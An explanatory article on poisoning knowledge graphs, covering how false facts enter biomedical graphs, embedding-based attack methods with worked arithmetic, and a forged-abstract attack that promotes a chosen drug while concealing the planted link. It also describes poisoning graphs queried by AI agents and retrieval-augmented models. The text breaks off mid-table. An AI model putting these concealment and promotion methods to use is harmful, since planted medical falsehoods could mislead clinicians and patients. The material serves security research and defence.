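# Knowledge graph poisoning: how planted false facts change what medical and other reasoning systems conclude

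## Knowledge graphs, how they are used, and how false facts get in

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which the nodes are entities, such as drugs, diseases or pieces of software, and the links are typed relations between them. Knowledge graph poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or deleting these facts, or the documents that supply them, to change the output of a system that relies on the graph. Much of the research on poisoning uses medical graphs, where a wrong conclusion can lead a system to recommend the wrong drug.

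### Triples

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, one fact written as (subject, relation, object). Lu, Goi and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical Knowledge Graph*, define a graph as G = (E, R, F), where E is a set of entities, R a set of relations and F a set of triples, each joining two entities by one relation (F ⊆ E × R × E). A very small graph, with invented drugs, diseases and genes, might hold six triples:

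- (Pexatril, treats, Marlow fever)
- (Pexatril, binds, KRV1)
- (Orvalin, binds, KRV1)
- (KRV1, associated with, Marlow fever)
- (Brenitol, treats, Hask syndrome)
- (TSN4, associated with, Hask syndrome)

Many relations hold in only one direction. *Constructing knowledge graphs and their biomedical applications* gives the example that a compound treats a disease but not the reverse, whereas "resembles" holds in both directions.

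No triple links Orvalin to Marlow fever. But Orvalin and Pexatril both bind the gene KRV1, and Pexatril treats the fever, so a researcher might well think Orvalin is worth testing. Suppose an attacker adds the false triple (Brenitol, binds, KRV1). Brenitol then becomes a candidate for Marlow fever for the same reason as Orvalin, although the planted fact (a false triple that an attacker has gotten into the graph) does not mention the disease.

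### How biomedical graphs are built

To build a knowledge graph, developers collect and clean data, extract relations, match the different names that sources use for the same thing, and load the result into a graph database. Users then query the database in a language such as Cypher or SPARQL. Lu and colleagues also check that each relation joins entities of the right types. Graphs differ most in whether people or software extract relations from the literature.

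People did much of the reading behind Hetionet, a graph for finding new uses for existing drugs. *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* (Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines 29 public resources. Curators at databases such as DrugBank took its 11,571 links between drugs and the genes whose proteins they bind from the literature, and the links cite 10,646 publications. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes PrimeKG, which follows the same approach on a larger scale. PrimeKG merges 20 resources and has separate relations for a drug's approved uses, its off-label uses and the diseases in which doctors should avoid it. Matching names was hard even with expert sources. One vocabulary lists 192 subtypes of autism, another lists 37, and a third has 6 entries.

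In *A global network of biomedical relationships derived from text*, Percha and Altman (2018) used software to build the network, known as GNBR, from abstracts in which a tool called PubTator had already marked the chemicals, genes and diseases. A parser found the chain of words connecting two marked names within a sentence, and a clustering method, with some labelling by hand, sorted the chains into themes such as "inhibits" or "treatment". Each link in the network represents a single sentence from the literature.

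The Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph, or DRKG, combines both kinds of source. According to the counts published with the data (Ioannidis, Song and colleagues, 2020, *Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph*), it contains all of Hetionet's links, plus links from GNBR, DrugBank and several other sources. Of its 83,895 links between compounds and diseases, 77,782 come from GNBR. Anyone who looks up treatments in DRKG is therefore relying mostly on links that software extracted from single sentences.

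More recent graphs use a language model to extract triples from papers. *MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran an open-weight model over 10,014,314 PubMed abstracts. The model processes each abstract several times, and the share of runs that produce a given triple becomes its confidence score. The system discards triples that score below 0.6. If another paper yields the same triple, the score rises. In the paper's example, scores of 0.7 and 0.9 combine to 1 − (1 − 0.7)(1 − 0.9) = 0.97. If a new paper gives a different relation between the same two entities, the model chooses which one to keep. Two experts each judged a little over 86% of a sample of 2,767 triples valid, so up to one in seven misreported its abstract with no attacker involved. The score reflects how consistently the model extracts a claim and how often papers repeat it. Neither measures whether the claim is true,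 so a forged abstract with one clear sentence could score well.

| Graph | Size | Main source of its links |
|---|---|---|
| Hetionet (2017) | 47,031 entities, 2,250,197 triples | 29 public resources, many of them curated |
| GNBR (2018) | 2,236,307 triples | Software reading abstracts |
| DRKG (2020) | 97,238 entities, 5,874,261 triples | Hetionet, GNBR and other databases |
| PrimeKG (2023) | 129,375 entities, 4,050,249 triples | 20 curated or experimental resources |
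| MedKGent (2025) | 156,275 entities, 2,971,384 triples | A language model reading abstracts |

Larger ones exist. *BioMedGraphica* describes a merger of 43 curated databases with 27,232,091 relations.

Builders reuse each other's graphs and inherit the mistakes in them. In *VITAGRAPH*, Madeddu, De Carlo and colleagues (2025) cleaned DRKG, a widely used graph, removing 842,262 duplicate rows, resolving 2,508 redundant compound identifiers and deleting 1,122 rows in which several entities seemed to have been merged into one node. These ordinary errors had been in the graph for years. Most of the clean-up dealt with format, naming and duplication. No step compared a triple with the paper it came from, so a false triple in the right format would have stayed in the graph.

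Provenance helps here. It is the record of which source, process or person put a fact into the graph. *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph* (2026) presents OptimusKG, which takes 327,924 links between genes from PrimeKG and names the older databases behind them. But provenance is often incomplete. Every Cure, a nonprofit that looks for new uses for existing drugs, reports 81.15 million links on the development dashboard for its graph, 3.54 million of which lack provenance.

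### How systems draw conclusions from a graph

Drug researchers are mostly interested in links that are missing from the graph. In link prediction, a program learns an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for every entity and relation, and uses these to compute how plausible any triple is. It then ranks the candidate triples that are absent from the graph. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2024) explains that, during training, the program adjusts the numbers until triples in the graph score higher than corrupted copies, in which another entity replaces the subject or object. Training treats every triple in the graph as true, including planted ones. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* applies link prediction to Alzheimer's disease, with all 7,957 drugs in PrimeKG as candidates. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*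 (Huang, Chandak and colleagues) presents TxGNN, a related kind of model trained to suggest drugs for diseases with few or no treatments.

A system can also rank candidates without embeddings. Himmelstein and colleagues estimated the probability of treatment for 209,168 drug–disease pairs from the types of path that connect each drug to the disease. Two such paths connect Orvalin to Marlow fever, one through the gene alone and one through the gene and then Pexatril. Both types were among the 1,206 the researchers tested, and both raised the probability in their final model. The false triple about Brenitol creates both paths.

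Other systems answer questions that take several steps. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, use the example of a security analyst who asks how to mitigate malware that targets BusyBox, a software package, and launches denial-of-service attacks. The system finds the malware linked to BusyBox and the malware linked to denial-of-service attacks, keeps what appears in both sets, and follows the "mitigate-by" relation to an answer. Exact matching fails when a link is missing and becomes very slow as queries grow, so recent systems carry out each step on embeddings and return the entity closest to the result. A false fact near the start of the chain affects every step after it.

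A graph can also supply evidence to a language model. In KG-RAG, the model answers from triples retrieved from an existing knowledge graph. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* describes one such system, DrugGPT, in which one model identifies the information needed to answer a question, another retrieves it from a graph of diseases, symptoms and drugs, and a third writes the answer. When a language model has extracted the graph from documents, the method is usually called GraphRAG, which is also the name of Microsoft's system. Zhang and colleagues tested their extracted graph with five language models on seven sets of medical questions, and retrieving from it gave better results than answering without retrieval in every case. People build these systems for that gain, which depends on the model using what it retrieves.

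Finally, an AI agent can query the database directly. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that look up facts about a company's software in a graph of about 42 million nodes. The agent sends a query through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and reasons from the rows that come back. Because this process uses no embedding or ranking by similarity, a planted fact that matches the query comes back exactly as the attacker wrote it. In an embedded graph, the same fact would instead affect the numbers that represent many neighbouring entities.

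### Where a false fact can enter

Publishing a document takes the least access, since anyone who can post a preprint can get a sentence to the extraction software. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses this route. The software extracts a link from a forged abstract, and the link changes the ranking of a drug. The attacker never edits the graph directly, but cannot be sure that the software will extract the intended relation. Xi and colleagues consider the risk greatest in fields such as cybersecurity, where builders have to add new reports from open sources quickly. They write that biomedical builders rely more on curated sources, but that the growing size of the graphs pushes them to use third-party data as well.

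Some sources, such as Wikidata, let the public edit them directly. *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights* lists Wikidata among the resources comparable to Hetionet. An attacker needs no special permission to add a false fact there, but the edit must get past other editors and remain in place until a graph builder next copies the data.

The ingestion pipeline, the programs that fetch and load the data, is a harder target. Chandak and colleagues downloaded most of their source files from the databases' own websites in the spring and summer of 2021, and used one file, with 84,038 links between genes and diseases or symptoms, without further processing. To exploit this step, an attacker would have to control the upstream file, a maintainer's account or the loading code, but the false triples would then arrive in the correct format and under the name of a reputable source.

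An attacker with write access to the database can skip all of this. Yang and colleagues regard direct manipulation of a graph as impractical in the real world, which is reasonable for a published research graph, where changing one's own copy affects nobody else, but less convincing inside a company. In the deployment that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues examined, the agents' tools shared one database session with no permissions for individual users, so any logged-in user could write to the graph. An outsider could get the same access by tricking an employee into running a query, or through login tokens stored on a machine. The attacker can then create new nodes and links, or alter a property of an existing node, such as its security status, which leaves the node's genuine history intact.

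### Goals, budgets and measures

Most attacks in this literature aim either to promote a fact, by making a false triple look plausible or a chosen drug rank higher, or to suppress one, by making a true triple look implausible. Sharma and colleagues describe both kinds, and either can work by adding, deleting or modifying triples. An attacker might instead try to lower accuracy across the whole graph, but that is easier to notice because routine test queries start to fail. Xi and colleagues therefore require an attack to leave queries other than the chosen ones nearly unaffected. They also distinguish two kinds of attack on chosen queries. A targeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong answer, while a backdoor attack must make every query containing a certain pattern return one particular answer.

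An attack also depends on how much the attacker knows. Xi and colleagues assume the attacker knows only part of the graph and the general type of embedding, and uses these to build a stand-in to practise on. This assumption is easily met for public graphs. DRKG, for example, is free to download and includes trained embeddings.

The budget is the number of triples, nodes or documents that the attacker adds or changes. It has to be stated with its unit, because one abstract may yield several triples or none, and one new node may bring several links.

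Suppose a system ranks drugs for five diseases. The middle column below gives the rank of the correct drug in the clean graph. The last column gives the rank of Brenitol, which treats none of the five, after an attacker tries to promote it.

| Disease in the query | Correct drug, clean graph | Brenitol, poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow fever | 1 | 1 |
| Selk disease | 2 | 1 |
| Dunmore palsy | 4 | 1 |
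| Orrin anaemia | 10 | 6 |
| Tarn colitis | 20 | 40 |

Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks in the top k. The five correct drugs rank 1st, 2nd, 4th, 10th and 20th, so four are in the top ten and Hits@10 is 80%. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by each correct answer's rank, which here is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/10 + 1/20) / 5 = 0.38. MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. A fall from first to second place lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from tenth to twentieth lowers it by only 0.05.

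Attack success rate is the share of attacked queries that return the attacker's answer. If only first place counts, an attack that ranks Brenitol first in three of five queries has a success rate of 60%. The same attack scores 80% if any place in the top ten counts, so success rates from two studies are comparable only when both use the same scoring rule.

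## Changing one link in an embedded graph

The false triple about Brenitol made the drug a candidate for Marlow fever without mentioning the disease. A false triple can have the same effect in a system that ranks drugs by their embeddings, because every triple about a drug helps set the numbers the system uses to score that drug against every disease.

### How a model scores a triple

To score a triple, DistMult, one of the simplest embedding models, multiplies the three embeddings position by position and adds up the products. With k numbers in each embedding, the score is:

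score(s, r, o) = s₁r₁o₁ + s₂r₂o₂ + … + sₖrₖoₖ

Swapping the subject and the object leaves this sum unchanged, so DistMult gives "the drug treats the disease" and "the disease treats the drug" the same score. ComplEx avoids this by using complex numbers and flipping the sign of the imaginary part of the object's numbers. TransE adds instead of multiplying. Its score, −‖s + r − o‖, is highest when the subject's numbers plus the relation's numbers equal the object's.

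Training raises the scores of stored triples above those of their corrupted copies by lowering a quantity called the loss. At each step, the program calculates the small change to each embedding that would reduce the loss fastest, and makes it. In DistMult, the fastest way to raise a triple's score by changing the subject's embedding is to add a small multiple of r₁o₁ to its first number, the same multiple of r₂o₂ to its second, and so on. If the relation's numbers are all 1, training on a "treats" triple adds a small multiple of the disease's embedding to the drug's.

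### A worked example

In a simple example, each embedding has two numbers. Drug A is (1.0, 0.2), disease D is (0.3, 1.0) and the relation "treats" is (1, 1). The score of A for D is 1.0 × 1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 × 1.0 = 0.50. Two other drugs score 0.75 and 0.76 for D, so A ranks third.

To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the loss is the negative of the score, that only A moves, and that training takes a single step of size 0.5. If the attacker plants (A, treats, D), A moves by 0.5 × (0.3, 1.0) to (1.15, 0.7). Its score for D becomes 1.15 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.045.

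Now suppose the attacker plants no fact about D and instead plants (A, treats, D2), where D2 is another disease with the embedding (0.2, 0.9). A's embedding moves by 0.5 × (0.2, 0.9) to (1.1, 0.65), and its score for D becomes 1.1 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 1.0 = 0.98.

| Planted fact | Embedding of A | Score of A for D | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.50 | 3 |
| (A, treats, D) | (1.15, 0.7) | 1.045 | 1 |
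| (A, treats, D2) | (1.1, 0.65) | 0.98 | 1 |

The triple about D2 achieves 88% of the gain of the direct triple, (A, treats, D), because the two diseases have similar embeddings. It may even suit the attacker better, because (A, treats, D) no longer appears among the new candidates once it is in the graph. With the triple about D2, A tops the list for D as an apparent discovery, and anyone who looks up the stored facts about D finds nothing false.

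In real training, the rivals, the diseases and the relation move too. Corrupted copies of the planted triple push some scores down, and the genuine triples about A keep pulling it back towards its old position. An attacker who wants to choose the best triple to plant has to account for all of these effects.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Testing each candidate triple by adding it to the graph, retraining the model and checking the effect on the target is infeasible at any realistic scale. FB15k-237, a standard test graph of general facts from the Freebase database, has about 14,500 entities and 237 relations, which gives some 3.4 million possible additions for a single subject.

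*Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) avoids retraining by using influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how much one training example affects a prediction.

Let θ be the model's parameters, including the embeddings, and let L(t, θ) be the loss on triple t. Training chooses θ to minimise the average loss over the n triples in the graph. Let g(t) be the gradient of the loss on t at the trained values, the list of slopes showing how the loss changes as each parameter changes. Let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss at the same values. It measures how quickly the slopes of the average loss change, and so how sharply the loss on the existing triples rises when the embeddings move.

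1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. The attacker plants a triple x, which adds its loss with a small weight ε. For one triple among n, ε is about 1/n. Training now settles at a new minimum, a small distance Δθ away, where the gradient of the average loss plus ε times the gradient for x is zero.
3. Over a small distance, the gradient of the average loss changes by HΔθ. So HΔθ + ε g(x) ≈ 0, which gives Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g(x).
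4. The loss on the target triple z changes by its gradient times the distance moved, which is g(z)ᵀΔθ ≈ −ε g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x).

The result is

fall in the target's loss ≈ ε × g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

A large positive value means that planting x makes the target look more plausible. Deleting a triple already in the graph is equivalent to giving it a weight of −1/n, so the target's loss rises by the same amount instead of falling. To suppress a fact, an attacker therefore deletes the stored triple with the largest positive value.

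The worked example fits this formula. The gradient with respect to A is −(0.3, 1.0) for the target and −(0.2, 0.9) for the planted triple about D2. Their dot product is 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96. Multiplying by the step size of 0.5 gives 0.48, which is the rise from 0.50 to 0.98. The simplified loss is linear, so it has no curvature and the fixed step must replace ε H⁻¹.

Curvature can greatly reduce the effect of the same planted triple, which is why an entity with many links is hard to move. Suppose many genuine triples constrain the second number in A's embedding, so that the Hessian has a value of 10 for that number and 1 for the first. The product becomes 0.06/1 + 0.90/10 = 0.15, less than a sixth of what it was.

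The attacker saves computation by training or downloading a single model and calculating H⁻¹g(z) only once for each target. Each candidate then requires only one gradient and one multiplication. The full Hessian is too large to store or invert, so Bhardwaj and colleagues approximated the product from samples of the training data. They also added a damping term because the loss of an embedding model is not convex and its Hessian may have no inverse. Even so, each target took about as long as one pass of training, and they limited their tests to 100 targets.

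The formula is an approximation for small changes near a minimum, so researchers can use it to choose an edit but not to prove that the edit will work. To test the edit, they make it, retrain the model from scratch and measure the target's new rank. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of estimate in their medical attack.

### Direct and indirect edits

The first systematic attacks on graph embeddings came two years earlier and used a simpler rule. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) found the direction in which moving the target's subject would lower the target's score fastest, then scored every possible edit by how far it would push the subject that way. A good triple to delete looks plausible with the subject in its current position and implausible after the move, while a good triple to add is the reverse. *Unifying Post-hoc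 Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) lists the same scoring among the methods for explaining a prediction, since the triples whose removal would hurt a prediction most are also the evidence for it.

Such direct edits involve the target's own subject, where someone checking the target would look first. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried indirect edits, which change a triple about a neighbouring entity and let the effect spread through training. The number of triples a defender would have to check grows exponentially with the distance between the edit and the target. The effect also weakens along the path, especially at entities with many other links, so the method favours paths through entities with few links.

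The attacks aimed to make each of 100 true triples, all held back from training, look less plausible. The two graphs were FB15k, the predecessor of FB15k-237, and WN18, which records relations between English words. The table gives the results for TransE, with the effect of the same number of random edits for comparison.

| Attack | WN18: edits per target | WN18: MRR (clean 0.39) | FB15k: edits per target | FB15k: MRR (clean 0.26) |
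|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deletion | 1 | 0.11 (random 0.36) | 4 | 0.19 (random 0.26) |
| Direct addition | 6 | 0.21 (random 0.30) | 8 | 0.24 (random 0.24) |
| Indirect deletion | 5 | 0.35 (random 0.44) | 20 | 0.22 (random 0.27) |
| Indirect addition | 20 | 0.32 (random 0.42) | 60 | 0.23 (random 0.25) |

Deleting one well-chosen triple did more damage on WN18 than adding six. For RESCAL, an older model related to DistMult, a single deletion cut Hits@10 from 72% to 5%. On FB15k, eight chosen additions lowered TransE's MRR no more than eight random ones did, but reduced Hits@10 slightly more, to 42% compared with 46%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs to the number of links per entity, which is much higher in FB15k. Choosing the edits took between 0.13 and 14 seconds per target on a laptop with 4 GB of memory.

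### One edit per target

Bhardwaj and colleagues reduced the number of edits to one per target. They tested DistMult, ComplEx, TransE and the small neural network ConvE on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, a harder version of WN18. All 100 targets were triples that the clean model ranked first, so MRR started at 1.00.

To choose a deletion, they ranked the triples that share an entity with the target by their influence on it. Besides the full estimate, they tried shortcuts that leave out the Hessian. The simplest multiplies the three embeddings of each triple without adding up the result, and measures how closely the list for a stored triple matches the list for the target (their cosine similarity). For an addition, they took the most influential triple and replaced one of its entities with the least similar entity in the graph, in the hope of cancelling its effect. These are the results for DistMult:

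| Edit | WN18RR: random | WN18RR: influence estimate | WN18RR: cosine similarity | FB15k-237: random | FB15k-237: influence estimate | FB15k-237: cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deletion | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| One addition | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The similarity measure takes less computation than the full influence estimate and did about as well. An attacker can therefore skip the hardest part of the mathematics, at least for simple models like DistMult. For ConvE on WN18RR, the similarity measure failed, leaving MRR at 0.87, while the influence estimate lowered it to 0.22.

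On FB15k-237, the fall in MRR caused by the attack is closer to 0.1 than to 0.4. MRR fell to 0.68 even when the researchers deleted random triples from anywhere in the graph, one per target. Removing 100 random triples out of 272,115 can hardly matter in itself. More likely, the original model had ranked some of the targets first partly by luck, and a newly trained model would have ranked them lower on clean data too.

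Adding false triples was a weak attack on both graphs, and against TransE on WN18RR, no method of choosing which triple to add did better than adding a random one next to the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this is because the targets that TransE ranked highest there involved hierarchical relations such as "has part", and a false triple with the same relation still gives the model information about where an entity belongs in the hierarchy.

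### Decoy facts

An attack can also lower a triple's rank by raising another triple above it. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) did this in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*. For each target triple, they chose a decoy, which is the same triple with a wrong subject or object, and planted facts from which the model would infer the decoy. They could not plant the decoy itself because the standard test ignores wrong answers already in the graph.

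They used three patterns of inference. For a target (s, r, o) and a decoy (s, r, o′), the planted facts are:

- Symmetry: (o′, r, s), the decoy with its ends swapped.
- Inversion: (o′, q, s), where q is the opposite of r, as "is owned by" is the opposite of "owns".
- Composition: (s, p, m) and (m, q, o′), two steps through a middle entity m that together imply r.

The attacker finds suitable relations by doing arithmetic on their embeddings. In DistMult, for example, multiplying the embeddings of two opposite relations element by element gives values close to 1. In TransE, adding them gives values close to 0.

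Each target has one decoy for its subject and one for its object, so symmetry and inversion need two additions per target and composition needs four. Symmetry worked best by a wide margin. The table shows MRR for true triples that the clean model ranked in the top ten, with decoys chosen by whichever of three methods did the most damage.

| Model | WN18RR: clean | WN18RR: random edits | WN18RR: symmetry | FB15k-237: clean | FB15k-237: symmetry |
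|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

For DistMult, the reason is that a triple and its reverse always have the same score. Planting the reversed decoy is therefore the same as planting the decoy, except that the test does not filter the decoy out. In a medical graph, this trick would produce triples in which a disease treats a drug, which a simple type check would reject.

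The other patterns were much less effective. The builders of FB15k-237 and WN18RR had removed opposite relations, so inversion had few to exploit. On the older WN18, which still has them, inversion was the most effective attack on ComplEx. Composition backfired against TransE on WN18RR, raising the MRR of the targets from 0.36 to 0.53, apparently because the extra paths helped the model learn true triples as well as decoys.

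The researchers attacked every target at once, with up to two additions per target. For DistMult on WN18RR, this meant 1,315 targets and up to 2,630 triples added to a graph of 86,835, an increase of about 3%. Some of the damage may come from the combined effect of all these edits, so an attacker with a single target could not count on the same result.

### Lowering accuracy across the whole graph

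All the attacks so far start from a chosen fact. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse at everything, without knowing which queries people will run. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed one that requires access to the graph but not the model. They learned logical rules from the graph, such as "if a person is born in a city and the city is in a country, the person is born in that country". In the deletion version, they removed triples that fit the most reliable rules. In the addition version, they took unreliable rules, made them worse by swapping in a different relation, and planted the false triples that followed, for instance that people are born in the country where they studied.

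The budget was 10% of the training triples, about 27,000 on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR. On FB15k-237, the attack's additions reduced TransE's Hits@10 from 48.2% to 42.3%, while random additions reduced it to 44.3%. The largest drops were in methods that themselves learn rules, such as NCRL, which fell from 60.9% to 43.7% on WN18RR, compared with 53.0% after random additions. Another model, R-GCN, did not get worse on WN18RR.

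The most recent study, *When Confidence Turns Against You* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), assumes less convenient access, giving the attacker only the plausibility scores that a prediction service returns. The attacker sorts the training triples by score into ten equal groups, picks one group, and replaces the subject, relation or object of some of its triples at random. The researchers altered 2%, 4% or 6% of the triples in five graphs and retrained eight kinds of model, in 9,792 runs overall.

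One of the graphs, UMLS, is biomedical but very small, with 135 entities. When the attack altered 6% of its 5,216 training triples, DistMult's MRR fell by 16.5%, compared with 14.7% when the same number were altered at random. Random changes did more harm to RotatE, lowering its MRR by 10.1%, compared with 6.3% for the attack. The largest fall was 44.5%, for DualE on WN18RR, where random changes lowered MRR by 30.9%. However, DualE's results were erratic, and it lost more with 2% of triples altered than with 4%.

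These comparisons also make the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. For each setting, Memariani and colleagues report the group of triples that did the most damage, but a real attacker would have to choose a group in advance. The researchers do find a pattern that could guide that choice. In dense graphs, the most damaging triples usually had fairly high scores but not the highest, probably because many other triples support the highest-scoring facts. In sparse graphs, the most damaging triples more often had low scores, since even a triple that fits poorly may be one of the few that mention an entity.

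Untargeted attacks require many changes. Altering 2% of DRKG, the drug repurposing graph, would mean changing more than 117,000 triples and would reduce accuracy only modestly. A targeted attack is the better choice for someone who wants to promote one drug.

### What the attacker needs to know and control

Zhang and colleagues, and both papers by Bhardwaj and colleagues, assume that the attacker has the trained embeddings of the model under attack. *MaSS* (2023) argues that attacks built on this assumption fail in practice. Later evidence suggests that the attacker can do without the embeddings, at least for deletions. In *LLMAtKGE*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose the edit. A filter narrows the triples around the target to a short list, and the language model, which has no access to the attacked model's embeddings, answers a multiple-choice question about which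 triple to remove.

With one deletion per target on WN18RR, this method lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.21, while the influence estimate, with full access, lowered it to 0.30. The reported gap for ConvE is far larger, 0.14 against 0.86, but that comparison is less reliable because Bhardwaj and colleagues had lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.22 with the same estimate. One example shows why inside knowledge adds so little. The target links "feverish" to "pyrexia", the medical term for fever, and the language model chose to delete the triple that links "pyrexia" back to "feverish", a choice anyone could have made by reading the list.

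Zhao and colleagues seem to find the opposite. When they used TransE to choose targeted deletions and applied them to other models on WN18RR, the deletions often did less damage than random ones. But they picked the attacks' targets at random and measured accuracy on every test triple, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an attack on one chosen fact carries over to another model.

Attackers who control the graph can do more damage, because the most damaging edits in these experiments are deletions, and few outsiders can delete a triple from a curated database. An outsider who publishes a paper or edits an open source can usually only add triples, and single additions have had little effect, whoever chose them. In tests by Li and colleagues on WN18RR, a chosen addition lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.92, and a random one lowered it to 0.97. On FB15k-237, the chosen addition did no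 better than the random one, lowering MRR to 0.67 compared with 0.66.

These experiments don't show that planted facts are harmless. Nearly all of them try to suppress a true fact, which keeps its genuine supporting triples after the attacker adds a false one. Promoting a drug is easier to do with additions because the attacker can simply add a triple that pulls the drug in the desired direction, as the worked example shows. Zhang and colleagues note that their method also works for promotion, but they tested it only for suppression.

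In federated training, an attacker can plant false facts in a victim's model without editing the victim's graph. Several organisations keep their graphs private and share only updates to their embeddings, which a server combines. *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) describes an attacker who infers which relations the victim's graph contains, trains a separate model on false triples, and feeds the resulting updates into the shared embeddings. With TransE on WN18RR, the attack made the victim's model predict the chosen false facts every time, and the model's ordinary performance hardly changed. Inspecting the victim's graph would not have revealed the attack, because every triple in it was still genuine.

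Outside the federated setting, the attacker also has to wait for the operator to next train the model before a planted triple affects the embeddings, and someone may remove the triple before then. There has been little research on limiting the effect of triples that are still in the graph when training starts. Sharma and colleagues found that research on embeddings had mostly concentrated on carrying out attacks. Both papers by Bhardwaj and colleagues propose training several models on different parts of the graph, so that no prediction depends on a handful of triples, but neither tests the idea.

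How far the benchmark results apply to medicine depends largely on how many links each entity has. Single deletions did severe damage in WN18RR, which has 2.3 triples per entity, and much less in FB15k-237, which has 21. PrimeKG has 31, Hetionet 48 and DRKG 60, which suggests that one edit would have little effect on a typical entity in a large biomedical graph. But the number of links varies widely within a graph. A common drug may have thousands and a rare disease only a few, and researchers most want a model's suggestions for rare diseases with few known treatments.

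## One forged abstract among 3.8 million medical papers

Yang and colleagues designed an attack called Scorpius that forges one abstract to make a chosen drug look like a treatment for a chosen disease, rather than editing the triples directly as in the benchmark experiments. They mixed the forgery with 3,818,528 real abstracts and checked how the drug's rank changed.

### From abstract to ranking

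The real abstracts come from Medline, a database of biomedical papers, and yield a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Yang and colleagues extracted the links with the method behind GNBR, which assigns a relation to the chain of words connecting two names in a sentence. A forged abstract goes through the same steps as a real one. The software ignores any chain missing from GNBR's table of known chains, so a false claim in unusual wording never reaches the graph. If sentences give different relations for the same pair, the software keeps the most common one. An embedding model then trains on the resulting triples and ranks every drug for the disease.

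The vote between sentences protects well-studied pairs. If 40 sentences report that a drug causes a condition, one forged sentence claiming that the drug treats it will be outvoted. But if no paper has linked the two, there are no other sentences to outvote the forged one.

### The effect of a single link

The researchers first inserted links directly, without an abstract, to measure how much effect one link could have. They took the 80 drugs that appear most often in Medline, paired each with five randomly chosen diseases, and planted a "treatment" link for each pair. Across three embedding models (DistMult, ConvE and ComplEx), the share of drugs ranked in the top ten for the paired disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share ranked first rose from 0.3% to 48.2%. ConvE was the hardest to mislead. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its design, in which nodes and links share most of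 the parameters, so one new link has less influence.

Single additions had much weaker effects on the benchmark graphs, where most attacks tried to suppress a fact instead of promoting one. The medical graph is also fairly sparse, with about ten links per node, and a disease picked at random may have very few. Even so, more than a third of the drugs stayed outside the top ten for a disease even though the graph now listed them as treatments for it.

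A direct link also has the same drawbacks as in the worked example with two diseases. It is easy to find, and it keeps the drug off the list of new candidates.

### Getting a false link extracted

The researchers next tested the extraction software. They sampled 2,000 drug–disease pairs that had no link in the graph. For each pair, they took a real abstract at random and replaced its drug and disease with the new pair. They then ran four extraction methods, one designed for biomedical text and three for general use. Each method linked at least 30% of the pairs.

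A plagiarism checker would easily catch such a copy, so the researchers also replaced some of the remaining words at random. Even with 60% of the words replaced, which turned parts of the text into gibberish, the methods still linked at least 20% of the pairs. For a method like GNBR's, only the words that connect the two names matter, so the rest of the abstract can be nonsense. The test counted any relation between the drug and the disease, so the share of pairs that would gain a "treats" link is probably lower.

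### Choosing which link to plant

Scorpius collects 20 nodes around the drug and 20 around the disease, then considers every possible link among them, with every type of relation. The link it plants therefore doesn't have to connect the drug to the disease. Scorpius drops links that are already in the graph and any whose combination of node types and relation never occurs there, so whatever it plants will pass a basic type check.

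Each remaining candidate x gets two scores. The poisonous score, P(x), is the influence estimate from the attacks on embeddings, and predicts how much planting x would raise the plausibility of the target triple (drug, treats, disease). The concealing score, C(x), is the plausibility that the embedding model already gives to x itself. Scorpius turns each score into a probability across all the candidates and multiplies the two:

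p(x) = [exp P(x) / Σ exp P] × [exp C(x) / Σ exp C]

It plants the candidate with the highest result. Suppose an attacker wants to promote Brenitol, one of the invented drugs, for Marlow fever, and has only three candidates with these made-up scores:

| Candidate | P | C | Probability from P | Probability from C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Brenitol, treats, Marlow fever) | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.656 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
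| (Brenitol, binds, KRV1) | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.263 | 0.078 |
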